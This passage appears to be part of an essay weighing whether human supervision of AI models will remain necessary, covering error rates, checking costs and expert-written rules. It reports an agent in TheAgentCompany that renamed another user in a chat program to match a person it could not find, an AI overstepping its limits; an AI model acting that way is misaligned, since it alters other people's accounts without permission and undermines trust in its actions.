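Developers can write checks for requirements they have thought of, such as the need for the car to be at the car wash. The third step of the argument is about situations nobody has thought of, and for those it is fairly convincing today. But a future model might be able to check such cases, since it only needs to make different mistakes from the model it checks.

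### The argument that the need for people will shrink

The opposing argument is that what a model learns carries over to new cases, so each release removes errors that nobody listed or corrected individually. Errors therefore become rarer, and people have less and less to do. Alexander's prediction about larger models rests on this idea. Brown also expects models to keep improving with more data and computing power, and sees no sign yet of this levelling off.

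The rise in scores on SimpleBench's private questions and the transfer from mathematics training are good evidence for the first step, although both kinds of gain were uneven.

The dispute is about whether new releases improve as much in rare situations as in common ones. To test this directly, researchers could collect real requests from many trades, have people in each trade rate how unusual each request is, and keep the collection private. The results would strongly support the long-tail argument if errors on unusual requests hardly fell over successive releases, and the opposing argument if errors fell by the same proportion on unusual and ordinary requests.

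A lower error rate doesn't always mean less work for people. If the rate falls tenfold and people give models ten times as much to do, the number of errors stays the same. Rare errors also take a long time to find. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and each answer takes five minutes to check, people spend about 83 hours checking for every error they could catch. A company might reasonably stop checking restaurant recommendations at that error rate but keep checking drug doses.

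The conclusion that people must do the checking also depends on how well they do it. People miss errors too, and sometimes make the same ones as the model. In some situations, having the model stop may be safer than relying on a hurried human check.

The weakest part of the argument for supervision is the claim that it must be permanent. All the evidence comes from existing models, so it can't show that every later model will have the same weakness. The opposing argument has a similar gap, since the need for supervision could keep shrinking without ever disappearing.

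### Where experts become necessary

It may seem strange to ask an expert to correct a mistake that any adult can see. For standalone questions, nobody needs to.

Agents' work is less simple. Marcus and Davis describe results from TheAgentCompany, an early test with 175 office tasks, of which the best model completed 24%. One agent couldn't find the person it needed in a chat program, so it changed another user's name to that person's. Any colleague who saw this step would object. Another agent wrote plain text into a file called answer.docx, which should have been a Word document. The test's developers blamed this error on a lack of both common sense and background knowledge. Someone who had never used Word could easily miss it.

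Professional work has many requirements that are obvious only to people in the field. For example, a laboratory might ask whether to send tissue samples by ordinary post or by a more expensive overnight courier. This has the same structure as the car wash question, with price as the surface cue, but only someone who knows that the samples have to stay frozen will see why ordinary post is the wrong choice.

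An expert may also have to decide what counts as an error. On some medical scales a lower score means the patient is better, so the word "improved" beside a falling score can be correct. Once an expert has explained the scale, a lay person or a simple program can check every sentence that uses it. Experts can therefore do part of their supervision by writing rules, which takes far less of their time than reading every report.

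Those rules will again miss cases that nobody thought of. Each field has many rare cases of its own, and far fewer people can recognise a mistake about frozen samples than one about a car wash. If developers correct errors by collecting examples from people, mistakes that any adult can see may become rare well before mistakes that only specialists notice.
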